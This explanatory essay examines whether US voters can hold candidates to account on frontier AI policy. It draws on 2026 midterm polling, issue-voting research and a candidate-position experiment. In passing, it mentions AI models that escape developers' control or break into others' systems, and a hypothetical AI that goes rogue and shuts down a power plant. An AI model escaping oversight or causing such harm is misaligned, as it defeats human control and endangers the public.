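# Electoral accountability on AI: can and should voters make candidates commit to positions on advanced AI?

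## What electoral accountability means and what candidates can be asked about AI

Electoral accountability is the control voters have over politicians through their power to elect, re-elect or remove them. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon, 2012; first published 1999) calls one person accountable to another if both understand that the first has a duty to act on the second's behalf, and if the second has some power to reward or punish the first for how she does it. Employees are accountable to employers in this sense, and chief executives to their boards. Politicians are in a more awkward position because they answer to many voters who want different things.

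Frontier AI refers here to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of Congress from both parties were floating proposals on frontier AI about two months before the US midterm elections of November 2026. A series of cyber incidents had raised fears that developers were losing control of their models. Whether elections can hold politicians to account for their policy on frontier AI, and whether voters should make candidates commit to positions before the vote, depends first on how elections control politicians in general.

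### Choosing politicians and removing them

Elections can work by selection or by sanctioning. In selection, voters look for a candidate who will do what they want once in office, ideally even if nobody were watching. The evidence includes the candidate's promises, record, party and character. In sanctioning, voters keep or dismiss an officeholder based on what has happened. A politician who expects this and wants to stay in office has a reason to behave well before the election.

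A voter who worries about AI-run cyberattacks can use her vote to select or to sanction. She selects if she backs the Senate candidate who promises to require safety tests, which political scientists call prospective voting. She sanctions if an attack shuts down the local hospital and she votes against the sitting senator because of it, whatever that senator once promised. This is called retrospective voting.

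For selection, voters have to know before the election what a candidate is likely to do. For sanctioning, they have to know what the officeholder did, what resulted, and whether someone else was to blame. Fearon thinks voters see so little of this that elections make more sense as a way to pick good politicians than to discipline bad ones. Healy and Malhotra (2013) are less pessimistic. In *Retrospective Voting Reconsidered*, they review the research and conclude that voters who judge by results sometimes, but not always, give officials good incentives. Frontier AI adds another problem for sanctioning, because voters can punish officials for a disaster only after it has happened.

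In practice the methods overlap. When voters look back at a politician's failure, they may be learning what sort of politician they have as much as punishing her. A promise that helped a candidate win also gives voters something to judge her by at the next election, which is a large part of the case for getting promises in writing.

Both methods are imprecise. Maloy (2015) points out in *Intermediate Conditions of Democratic Accountability* that elections offer a choice of candidates and parties, while a referendum offers a choice of policies. Voters therefore have to use one vote to judge candidates on taxes, war, abortion and AI together. Maloy also separates responsiveness, meaning that politicians do what voters want, from accountability, meaning that the threat of losing office makes them do it. If voters want AI models tested, and a senator supports testing only because she read a frightening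 report, her position is responsive but is not a result of electoral accountability.

Stronger accountability is not always better. In *The Politician and the Judge*, the economists Maskin and Tirole model how re-election lets the public screen and discipline officials but also tempts those officials to pander to public opinion and give too little weight to the welfare of minorities. If the public is wrong about a technical question, a politician who fears the voters has an incentive to adopt the same mistaken position.

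### Five conditions

For votes to steer policy on frontier AI, five things have to be true:

1. Voters hold a view on the policy.
2. The view affects how they vote.
3. The candidates differ on it.
4. Voters can learn how the candidates differ.
5. The winners act as they said they would.

A failure at any step is enough to prevent electoral accountability. For example, if both candidates in a district favor the same testing law, even a well-informed voter who cares only about that law has no basis for choosing between them.

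The first four conditions are close to a list that Meier and Campbell (1979) drew up and tested in *Issue Voting*. Meier and Campbell also required that voters form the opinion before choosing a candidate, because many people pick a candidate first and then adopt that candidate's opinions. During the 1972 presidential campaign between Richard Nixon and George McGovern, interviewers questioned registered voters around Syracuse, New York, three times, and 626 people completed all three rounds. On each of eleven issues, Meier and Campbell counted the people who called the issue important, stayed on the same side of it from one interview to another, saw at least a small difference between the candidates, and placed both candidates on the correct side.

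On the average issue, 21.2% passed. The share was highest for the Vietnam War, at 36.8%, and lowest for political corruption, at 6.8%. Under a stricter test, in which people had to be certain where the candidates stood and give the issue the highest rating for importance, the average fell to 2.7%. But 81% of the sample passed the easier test on at least one issue, so most people followed some issue, though which one varied from person to person.

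The evidence was mixed on whether people chose candidates who shared their views or adopted the views of candidates they had already chosen. Over the campaign, people's views on the issues shifted toward their candidate's more than their choice of candidate shifted toward their views. But among those still undecided in September, 55% later voted in line with the views they already held, and 30% voted against those views.

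The study covered one metropolitan area more than fifty years ago, and Meier and Campbell thought the 1972 election was perhaps the most issue-centered in recent history. Frontier AI is newer and more technical than most of the issues they asked about. The share of voters who would pass the same tests on it today is probably no larger.

The conditions also reinforce one another. Krosnick (1988), in *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation*, used national surveys from the 1968, 1980 and 1984 presidential elections and found that people's policy opinions affected their candidate preferences more when they considered those opinions important. People who considered a policy opinion important also saw larger differences between the candidates. Part of the reason may be that they pay closer attention, but Krosnick also expected them to guess from party labels and endorsements when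 the candidates' own statements didn't make their positions clear. Guessing a candidate's position on AI from the party label is risky. In September 2026, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a Senate safety bill together, and another Republican, Josh Hawley, was planning an investigation of OpenAI.

Maloy adds two requirements that concern the system more than the individual voter. Politicians must want to keep their jobs enough for the threat of defeat to influence them, and voters must agree to some extent on what they are judging. If voters do not agree, a politician can offer each group something different and survive failure on any one subject.

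### Having an opinion and voting on it

The first two conditions are easy to confuse, because 70% support for a policy in a poll sounds like 70% of the vote. We need to distinguish three properties of an opinion. Suppose a pollster asks a woman whether the government should test frontier AI models before companies release them.

She says yes, which is the direction of her opinion. Its strength is how firmly she holds it. She may have made up her mind on the spot and be ready to change it after one good counterargument, or she may be immovable. Its salience is how much the issue affects her vote. She can be immovable about testing and still choose her senator based on grocery prices. Her neighbor may only lean toward testing but vote on it because he finds the two candidates alike on everything else.

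Strength and salience tend to go together, but only loosely. The average correlation between them in the Syracuse interviews was 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Salience is also relative because people have limited attention. A pandemic or a recession can push immigration out of voters' minds even though nobody has changed sides on it, according to Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists write for general readers. Pollsters usually try to measure salience with a most-important-issue question, which respondents answer by naming an issue or picking one from a list. Some scholars object that the answers reflect how bad things currently are as well as how important the issue is, and some doubt that the importance people state in a survey predicts their votes very well.

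A small group that cares strongly about an issue can defeat a larger group that cares less. Good Authority gives gun control and legal immigration as US examples, where polls show majority support for reform but legislation fails against a smaller number of opponents who vote, donate and write letters on that one issue. AI testing has wide support but could fail in the same way, or a few committed voters could advance it further than one would expect from its poll numbers.

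### Positions on frontier AI

A candidate who wants to be clear about frontier AI can take a position on at least six policies.

- Testing or review before release: a company could not put out a new frontier model until the government or an independent evaluator had examined it. A weaker version leaves the review voluntary, as the White House did in the framework it outlined to a handful of companies in August 2026.
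- Incident reporting: companies would have to tell the authorities, and perhaps the public, when a model escapes their control or breaks into someone else's systems. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and its co-signers complained that companies had not been fully open about such incidents with unreleased models.
- Liability: the law would settle who answers in court, and who pays, when a model does harm. A close relative is the "duty of care" in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm.
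- Preemption: a federal law or order would stop US states from making their own AI rules. It can be permanent or temporary, and a bipartisan House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had a time limit.
- A pause: companies would stop developing more capable systems, either for a set period or until they met some condition, such as proof of safety.
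- A ban on superintelligence: the law would forbid anyone to build AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so a voter who meets the phrase in a candidate's statement has to check which meaning the candidate intends.

A general question about "regulating AI" would miss how these policies combine. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. The ARI letter also called for binding federal standards and mandatory independent evaluation, but its signers wanted states to stay free to go further. A senator who backed the draft could fairly say that she had voted for AI safety, and an opponent could just as fairly say that she had voted to cancel her own state's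 protections. Senator Bernie Sanders planned to put a superintelligence ban and a broader pause into a single bill, but a candidate could easily support the ban and reject the pause.

Hardly anyone openly opposes "AI safety", so voters learn little from a candidate's general support for it. OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements in September 2026, according to LaCasse. Meier and Campbell called subjects like this "style issues", meaning that politicians can publicly take only one position on them. Their example was crime, which no candidate could favor. Candidates can, however, openly take opposite sides on preemption and a pause.

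Polls and press reports often merge all of this with other disputes about AI: where companies build data centers and who pays for the electricity, whether AI takes people's jobs, how chatbots interact with children, and how to deal with deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio of real people). For example, GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) quotes Noah Daponte-Smith of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who expected the issue to reach voters mainly through data center development and worker protection. The article also cites a poll in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively. A voter could view AI negatively because of a power bill, a lost job or a fear of human extinction, and would want something different from a candidate in each case. Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship in 2025 after linking high utility bills to a demand that data centers "pay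 their fair share", but her victory doesn't show what Virginians think about testing models before release.

Politicians also group different AI issues together. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, arguing for a new House committee on AI, said that AI was consistently among the top issues when he talked to voters at home, but he did not specify which AI issues they had raised.

Frontier companies train and run their models in data centers, so a candidate who blocks data center construction may slow those companies, whether or not she means to. But she hasn't taken a position on testing, liability or superintelligence by doing so, and a voter who wants to know her views on those still has to ask.

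### Who decides

In the United States, authority over AI is split between Congress, the president and the states. Congress can write any of the six policies into national law. The president can sign or veto what Congress passes, and can act alone through executive orders and federal agencies. GZERO Media notes that Trump has signed orders meant to curb state AI rules. States can pass their own laws unless federal law stops them. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to build in a "kill switch". In 2026 he signed one act under which the state will designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and another that creates a register of AI auditors.

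The right question therefore depends on the office. A candidate for a state legislature can promise to vote for incident reporting in that state but cannot deliver a national ban. A candidate for the US House can promise only one vote out of 435, so voters can fairly judge whether she kept her word by how she votes and what she sponsors, not by whether the law passes. But they can judge her votes only if a bill comes to a vote. By September 29, 2026, the Senate talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

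Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. They took 56 of the 100 Senate seats and, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), at least 258 of the 435 House seats. They take control in January 2027, while Donald Trump, a Republican who was not on the ballot, remains president.

ABC News attributed the result to anger over high prices and the Iran war and to concern about corruption, which suggests voters were punishing the president's party more than choosing among AI policies. The new majorities also fall short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto, so an AI law will need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes. The House can set up a committee without either. LaCasse reported that before the election House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with the power to compel testimony.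 Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it, though members of the committees that already handle AI might resist.

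## How high AI ranks among voters' concerns

Few American voters considered AI the most important issue in 2026. When pollsters asked voters to choose the most important issue from a list, about 1% picked AI. When voters could pick two, 4% to 6% included it. Other polls found more concern, and much of the difference comes from how pollsters asked. In one firm's polling, AI ranked ahead of guns, climate change and abortion, and in another poll, more than a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct.

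### In voters' own words

*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that Pew Research Center ran from July 6 to 12, 2026. Pew asked 2,779 registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear their district's candidates for Congress talk about. The question was open-ended, so voters answered in their own words and Pew sorted the answers into categories afterward. Economic issues drew 29%, including 15% for the cost of living. Government ethics and reform came next at 9%, followed by immigration at 7%, healthcare at 5%, and foreign policy and Trump at 4% each. AI does not appear in Pew's published table, which goes no lower than 4%.

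Pew asked what candidates should talk about, so its results bear directly on whether voters want commitments from them. Voters who wanted candidates to take a position on AI could have said so, but fewer than one in 25 mentioned it.

An earlier open question found even less concern. From November 10 to 13, 2025, interviewers for Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked for "the most important political issue right now". The economy drew 44% and politics 25%. Technology rounded to 0%, meaning fewer than ten of the 2,000 voters named it.

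Open-ended poll questions tend to understate concern about a new issue because nothing in them reminds people of it. The results also depend on how pollsters categorize the answers. Napolitan News Service (2025) does this with a tool built on Google's Gemini model. An answer such as "robots taking our jobs" could fall under technology or the economy.

### Picking from a list

Poll respondents don't have to think of AI themselves if they choose from a list that includes it. For its *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), the polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,012 likely voters from June 11 to 14. They chose "the biggest issue facing the country today" from a list of 16, then the second biggest. The most common first choices were the cost of living (29%), political corruption (14%) and the state of democracy (13%). AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, for a total of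 4%.

About ten people, or 1% of this sample, picked AI as their first choice. Race relations, the environment, drug abuse, taxes, education and gun rights also got 1% each, even though taxes and guns are clearly politically relevant. Echelon's question doesn't measure whether the people who picked AI would vote on it or just found it the most interesting item on the list.

Including second choices raises AI's total slightly, to 4%, which is level with taxes and drug abuse and ahead of race relations (3%) and abortion, education and gun rights (2% each). That order is uncertain because the sample is small, with a margin of error of 3.7 points.

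Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) also found that 1% of respondents chose AI. From May 5 to 14, Navigator asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts which issue Congress should make a top priority. Echelon asked about the state of the country instead, but the result for AI was the same.

On other issues, question wording and format can greatly affect poll results. In Navigator's survey, 2% picked the conflict with Iran. That same month, 12% of voters answered "Iran" to an open question about the most important issue, according to Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026). The two samples differed, and people may think a war important without wanting Congress to put it first. Still, a sixfold gap on a subject in the news every day is a good reason not to treat any single figure as the true measure of how much voters care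 about AI.

Some polls leave AI off the list of issues. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) shows that in February 2026 the firm offered 1,061 likely midterm voters eight issues: the economy, immigration, national security, healthcare, education, energy policy, taxes and climate change. The economy came first with 48%, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026). Voters whose main concern was AI had to pick another issue or say they weren't sure, so AI's absence from the results is not evidence of how much voters cared about it.

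Just before the election, AI appeared in a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that the economy and living costs ranked well above it. This fits the Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026), which found in October that voters of both parties agreed on what the next Congress should work on.

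### Rating each issue separately

Pollsters can also ask about the importance of each issue separately. This produces much higher numbers because people don't have to choose between issues. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their vote in Pew's survey of September 28 to October 4, 2026. Three months earlier, 29% had named economic issues in response to Pew's open question. The economy may have worried people more by October, but most of the gap surely comes from the format, since a voter can call ten issues very important and still cast her vote because of one.

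Ratings also pick up how agitated people are in general. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found in October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities, and that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that Democrats were also 17 points more likely than Republicans to be extremely motivated to vote. Because an angry voter's high rating may reflect her mood as much as the issue, some political scientists ask people to rank issues. Hare and Lupton (2024), in *Priority Voting*, measured salience with both traditional ratings and rankings of their own design, to compare what each shows about how voters' priorities relate to one another.

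Concern about AI appears very high when pollsters ask about it by itself. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) reports a March 11, 2026 survey of 6,594 people in which 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. This question measured concern rather than how much the issue matters to people's votes, but a campaign could easily present the result as proof that AI is a top issue.

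In the same survey, Blue Rose found that 56% of respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job within a year because of AI. When the question asked about losing a job within a year without mentioning AI, 52% were concerned. Since job losses from AI are included in all job losses, one would expect the general worry to be at least as common. Mentioning AI seems to have raised concern by itself, which is a reason to interpret the survey with caution.

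### How AI outranked guns and abortion

Slides from Blue Rose, the firm of the Democratic data analyst David Shor, are the source of the claim that AI had passed guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion in importance. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported this claim and, further down, that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues.

The ranking comes from a "maxdiff" (maximum difference) experiment. Each person sees a few issues at a time and picks the most important, and often the least important too. Different people see different combinations, and the pollster then ranks all the issues by how well each does against the others. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a slide deck for the climate coalition America Is All In, reports that people were asked which issue is "the most important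 facing America today". Blue Rose gave no sample size for the ranking.

Direct comparisons between issues favor those that many people find fairly important, while a pick-one question favors those that a few people find more important than anything else. Suppose five voters out of 100 put guns first and AI last, while the other 95 put AI in the middle of their lists and guns near the bottom. Guns would get 5% in a pick-one poll and AI would get nothing, but AI would beat guns in 95 out of 100 direct comparisons. The five voters who put guns first might still be a greater electoral threat to a member of Congress than the other 95.

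So AI can place above abortion in Blue Rose's ranking even if almost no voters put it first. Echelon's second choices are consistent with this, although AI trailed the environment there. The finding is also from early 2026, and AI's lead over gas prices may not have lasted, since by Election Day most voters in the AP Voter Poll were worried about gas prices.

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, attacked the Blue Rose slides as a campaign document. It pointed out that the last slides tested which messages on AI raised support for Democrats, and that one tested advertisement claimed AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. It also objected to questions that made people choose between helping workers and enriching technology companies. These are serious objections to using Blue Rose's numbers on what voters want done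 about AI. They apply less to the ranking, which listed AI among 39 issues without any argument about it. Even if accurate, the ranking put 28 issues above AI.

### What drove the vote

Surveys of people who have just voted don't depend on guesses about who will turn out, as preelection polls do. *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026) reported that, among about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined. The economy was also voters' biggest concern in NBC's exit poll, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026).

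Neither result settles how AI ranked, because voters could choose it only if it was one of the listed answers. Exit pollsters did ask about one AI subject, data centers, and large majorities opposed having them in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But that finding doesn't show how much the issue affected their choice of candidate.

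The most direct figure comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Cygnal's chief executive, Brent Buchanan, who told a Newsweek webinar a week after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". Here, at least, AI was clearly on the list. Buchanan's figure comes without the question's wording or the sample size, so it deserves less weight than Echelon's published results. Someone who always votes Democratic may also name whichever issue sounds like a good reason. Experiments avoid that problem by changing a candidate's position on AI and measuring whether support changes.

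When Cygnal asked respondents which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A new member of Congress could therefore regulate AI companies with the public's approval, but she would have little reason to think that the issue had won her the seat or that she would lose it by doing nothing.

Congressional staff expected much the same. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living got 93%, and AI and data centers together got 6%. Democratic and Republican staffers barely differed on AI, at 7% and 5%. Staffers' expectations matter because politicians respond to the pressure they think they are under. If their aides tell them that hardly anybody votes on AI, a poll showing strong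 support for safety testing may not sway them.

### Change during 2025 and 2026

Blue Rose has the best evidence that AI's salience was growing. It found that AI rose in importance more than any other issue it tracked over the year to early 2026, though from a very low starting point. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in one set of slides and 30th out of 40 in the other.

Other polls cannot confirm the rise, mostly because pollsters had not been asking about AI. Echelon Insights' *December 2025 Omnibus Topline* (2025) used the same question as in June 2026, but its list of 15 issues did not include AI. AI got 1% when Echelon added it to the list. Navigator has no AI figure for its four earlier surveys, which go back to February 2025. Both firms presumably added AI because they thought it was becoming more important, but their figures are only a baseline for measuring later change.

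YouGov changed the question format of its long-running tracker in June 2025. Before then, according to YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US*, people first rated every issue and then chose among the ones they had rated equally. Since then, they have chosen from the full list at once. Differences between results from before and after June 2025 could therefore reflect the new format rather than a change in opinion.

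The evidence is therefore consistent with a real rise in the number of people who give AI some importance, but not much of a rise in the number who put it first. It doesn't show in any detail what happened between the summer's cyber incidents and the election. But Cygnal's postelection figure would be hard to explain if those incidents had made AI a leading reason to vote.

### Believing in extinction and ranking other issues higher

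Voters can fear AI without treating it as a top issue. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters nationwide between May 29 and June 3 and reported the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The poll found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The 25% in the title are those who thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue.

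"Don't care" goes too far, since a person can care a great deal about her third most important issue. Out of every 100 voters, 27 thought extinction likely, and 25 of those left AI out of their top two issues, so 2 included it. Six voters in all included AI, so the other 4 must come from the 73 who did not call extinction likely. AI was therefore a top-two issue for 7.4% of the voters who thought extinction likely and 5.5% of the rest.

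Rounding makes both rates very rough. A published figure of 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% and 6% are rounded the same way. Believers who ranked AI could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 3% of voters, which means believers could have been anywhere from half as likely to about three times as likely as other voters to rank AI. Sampling error widens the range further, so the poll cannot establish that believing in extinction makes a voter any more likely to treat AI as a priority.

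Even so, at least 89% of the people who thought extinction likely put two other issues ahead of AI, however the figures were rounded. If the published figures are close, about two-thirds of the voters who did rank AI weren't among those who thought extinction likely. They may have been thinking of jobs, children, power bills or something else. A candidate therefore could not assume that talking about superintelligence would reach voters who prioritize AI.

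### Why fear does not become a priority

The Argument's director of political data, Lakshya Jain, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger of AI stays theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives. Echelon's June survey supports this view. In it, 43% of likely voters expected AI to be more harmful than helpful for humanity, but only 30% expected it to make their own lives worse. Another 28% thought it would make their lives better, and 25% expected no effect.

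Some people may also not mean much by "likely", since it is easy to agree with a frightening statement in an online survey. ITIF made a similar complaint about Blue Rose's finding that 69% expected AI smarter than humans to be mostly harmful, which it called a science-fiction hypothetical. It preferred another Blue Rose result, that 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. But that result is no more reliable, because when Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society and offered "not sure" as an answer, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. Opinions that change this much with the wording are probably not yet strong enough to decide many votes.

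The fear still matters because it could be latent opinion, political scientists' term for views that do not affect votes now but could if an event or an opponent stirred them up. Jain compared it to opinion on *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights until the court overturned it in 2022. Overturning it was unpopular beforehand, but Jain said that the polls had not shown how badly this would hurt Republicans until it happened. Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would make AI affect votes in the same way. Jain said that anyone who claimed to know how AI would play out was lying.

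The parties have also given voters little choice on AI. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 23% agreed with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. No more than 33% agreed with neither party on any of the other eleven subjects. AI's low rank among voters' concerns may therefore be partly a result of how little candidates offer on it, as well as a cause.

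Voters were also paying attention to other subjects. In Pew's October survey, 44% of registered voters thought of their vote as a vote against Trump. Such a voter could be worried about frontier AI and willing to see it regulated, but still vote for the Democrat in her district without checking the candidate's views on AI.

### AI inside answers about jobs and prices

AI could matter more to voters than these polls show, because all of them count a voter who picks "jobs and the economy" because she expects software to replace her as an economy voter. Blue Rose argues that voters see rising costs and AI as "one unified threat" from a system that favors the rich. It also found that 53% believed more use of AI would raise their electricity bills.

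Campaign workers heard similar things. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates in Texas and Michigan, told the Newsweek webinar that young union members were anxious about what AI would do to the careers they were starting. But he also said that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI". They felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, a feeling that would be hard to categorize in a poll.

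ITIF believes instead that Blue Rose wrongly attributed ordinary anger about inflation and wages to AI. This view has some support, since economic worries ranked highest long before AI became a campaign issue. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* draws on answers from 10,492 people since 2023 to an open question about the country's most important problem, and the economy and inflation led throughout. The economy's share in Napolitan's open question also rose from 30% to 44% within about a month in the fall of 2025. Fear of AI is unlikely to have grown that quickly, and technology was still at 0% afterward.

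In Echelon's June 2026 survey, 23% of likely voters put jobs and the economy first or second, and some of them may have been thinking of AI. If one in ten were, AI's total would rise from 4% to about 6%. If half were, it would reach about 15% and pass immigration. Echelon did not ask why they chose jobs, so its survey cannot rule out either case, though half seems far too high given that only 30% of voters expected AI to make their lives worse.

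Even a large hidden vote on AI might be about jobs rather than frontier AI. In Blue Rose's March survey, 54% wanted the government to respond to AI job losses mainly by making sure there were new jobs, and 17% preferred direct income support. A candidate could promise either without saying whether companies should have to test their models before release.

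## Whether a candidate's position on AI changes votes

A candidate's position on AI probably changes few votes, though a few can decide a very close race. In experiments, voters of both parties respond well to candidates who want to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Researchers have much less evidence about candidates who want frontier models tested before release or their development paused, and most of it comes from polls by groups with a stake in the answer.

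### When a voter switches

Suppose a woman who usually votes Republican prefers the Democrat's position on AI. Let *d* be the gap she sees between the two candidates on AI, *w* the weight she gives the subject, and *p* her preference for the Republican on party and everything else. She switches if

*w* × *d* > *p*

Say she scores the candidates' AI positions from 0 to 10 and gives the Republican 3 and the Democrat 8, so *d* is 5. If *p* is 20, she switches only if *w* is above 4, which means a point on AI counts more than four times as much to her as a point on anything else. An independent who sees the same gap on AI but only slightly prefers the Republican, with a *p* of 2, switches if *w* is above 0.4.

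Unless the voter sees a gap, *d* is zero and no amount of worry about AI will change her vote. Party loyalty matters less in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, so a position on AI could count for more in a Republican primary in Utah than in the general election there.

A candidate's position on AI could change votes even if AI ranks low among voters' priorities in polls. A voter may care most about grocery prices but choose between two candidates on AI because both seem equally hopeless on prices.

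### How far AI could move a result

After the November 2026 election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan put the share of votes driven by AI at 1%, as Mills reported. Suppose AI decided those votes and they split 80 to 20 for the candidate with the stricter position on AI. That candidate gets 0.8% of all votes from this group and her opponent 0.2%, so the margin moves by 0.6 points. In a House district where 300,000 people vote, that is 1,800 votes.

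The calculation assumes the 80 to 20 split, and it also assumes that these voters would have divided evenly if AI had not come up. AI adds 0.4 points to the stricter candidate's margin if they would have favored her by 60 to 40 anyway, and 0.8 points if they would have favored her opponent by 60 to 40.

A shift of 0.6 points changes the winner only if the race is closer than that and the AI voters favor the candidate who would otherwise lose. Some races were that close in 2024, when the Republican Dave McCormick won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania by about 0.2 points, the Democrat Elissa Slotkin won one in Michigan by about 0.3, and a House race in California was decided by 187 votes. But in 2026 the Democrats won at least 258 House seats, 40 more than they needed for a majority, so an effect of this size could have decided a few seats but not control of the chamber.

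### The Institute for Family Studies experiment

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested whether a candidate's position on AI affects voters' support for that candidate. They surveyed almost 6,200 voters for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life. The sample was national, with extra respondents in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. The survey ran in December 2025 and included just over 500 people in Utah (Institute for Family Studies, *Utah Poll*, 2026).

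Each respondent considered either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their own district in 2026. They were told that the candidate supported one of three policies: laws making AI companies liable for harm to children, laws limiting state regulation of AI, or faster permits for power plants that supply AI data centers. They then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Each respondent got one of the six combinations of party and policy at random.

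Toscano and Stone calculated a net effect for each policy by subtracting the share who were less likely to support the candidate from the share who were more likely. They counted conservatives who hadn't voted in 2024 with Trump's voters, and liberals who hadn't voted with Kamala Harris's. The net effects ran in these directions:

| Candidate supports | Harris voters | Trump voters nationally | Trump voters in the six states |
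|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm to children | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Limits on state AI laws | Negative | About neutral | Negative, especially in Michigan and Louisiana |
| Faster permits for data center power | Negative | About neutral | Negative |

Among both parties' voters combined, views on AI in all six states were similar to views nationwide. Kentuckians were slightly less hostile to AI, and people in Louisiana, Utah and Michigan were slightly more hostile.

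Toscano and Stone sorted all the states by how well Trump did in 2024 to see why Trump voters in the six states differed from those elsewhere. In the 17 states where he did best, Republican candidates who backed limits on state AI laws lost support among both parties' voters. In the 16 states where he did worst, Republican voters favored such candidates. Toscano and Stone concluded that backing such limits was riskiest for Republicans in safe Republican states, where they most need to worry about a primary challenger.

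The results for individual states are less certain. If a third of the Utah sample saw each policy, each result rests on about 170 people and has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, before dividing respondents by party. Michigan also fits the pattern poorly. Its Trump voters were among the most hostile to limits on state laws, yet across the closely divided states as a group, Republican candidates lost no support for backing such limits.

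Toscano and Stone advised readers to take what people said about changing their votes "with a grain of salt", but argued that random assignment still gave genuine causal estimates. Random assignment does mean that if liability gains a candidate more support than faster permits do, the difference comes from the policies and not from who happened to see each one. But it doesn't make people good at predicting their own behavior. Someone who is "less likely" to vote for the Republican may still vote for him, because the question didn't mention an opponent or ask for a choice. In the model's terms, the experiment shows which way AI pushes a voter but not whether the push is stronger than party loyalty, and Toscano and Stone went beyond that when they concluded that Trump voters in red states would switch.

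The institute had also campaigned against preemption and published three polls showing opposition to it. Toscano and Stone tried to keep the wording neutral, and some respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry. The short descriptions of the three policies seem fair.

A bigger limitation for frontier AI is that none of the three policies concerns testing before release, a pause or the loss of control over AI systems. Elsewhere in the survey, 69% of voters supported major penalties for a company whose AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, but Toscano and Stone did not test whether a candidate would gain by promising such penalties. Liability for harm to children is also an easy promise for voters to like, but a candidate gains little from making it if her opponent does too.

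### Experiments that offer a choice

Political scientists often use conjoint experiments to get closer to a real ballot. They show a respondent two invented candidates side by side, each with randomly assigned traits such as party, age, experience and positions on a few issues. The respondent picks one, then chooses again from a new pair.

Because the traits vary at random, researchers can isolate the effect of each one. Suppose candidates who support testing frontier models win 53% of their matchups and candidates who oppose it win 47%. Supporting testing then raises a candidate's chance of being chosen by 6 points on average. Researchers could also measure how often AI outweighs party. They would look at Republican respondents choosing between a Republican who opposes testing and a Democrat who supports it, and compare the share who choose the Democrat with the share who do so when both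 candidates support testing. Even this comparison would probably exaggerate the effect in a real election, because the list of traits tells every respondent where the candidates stand on AI.

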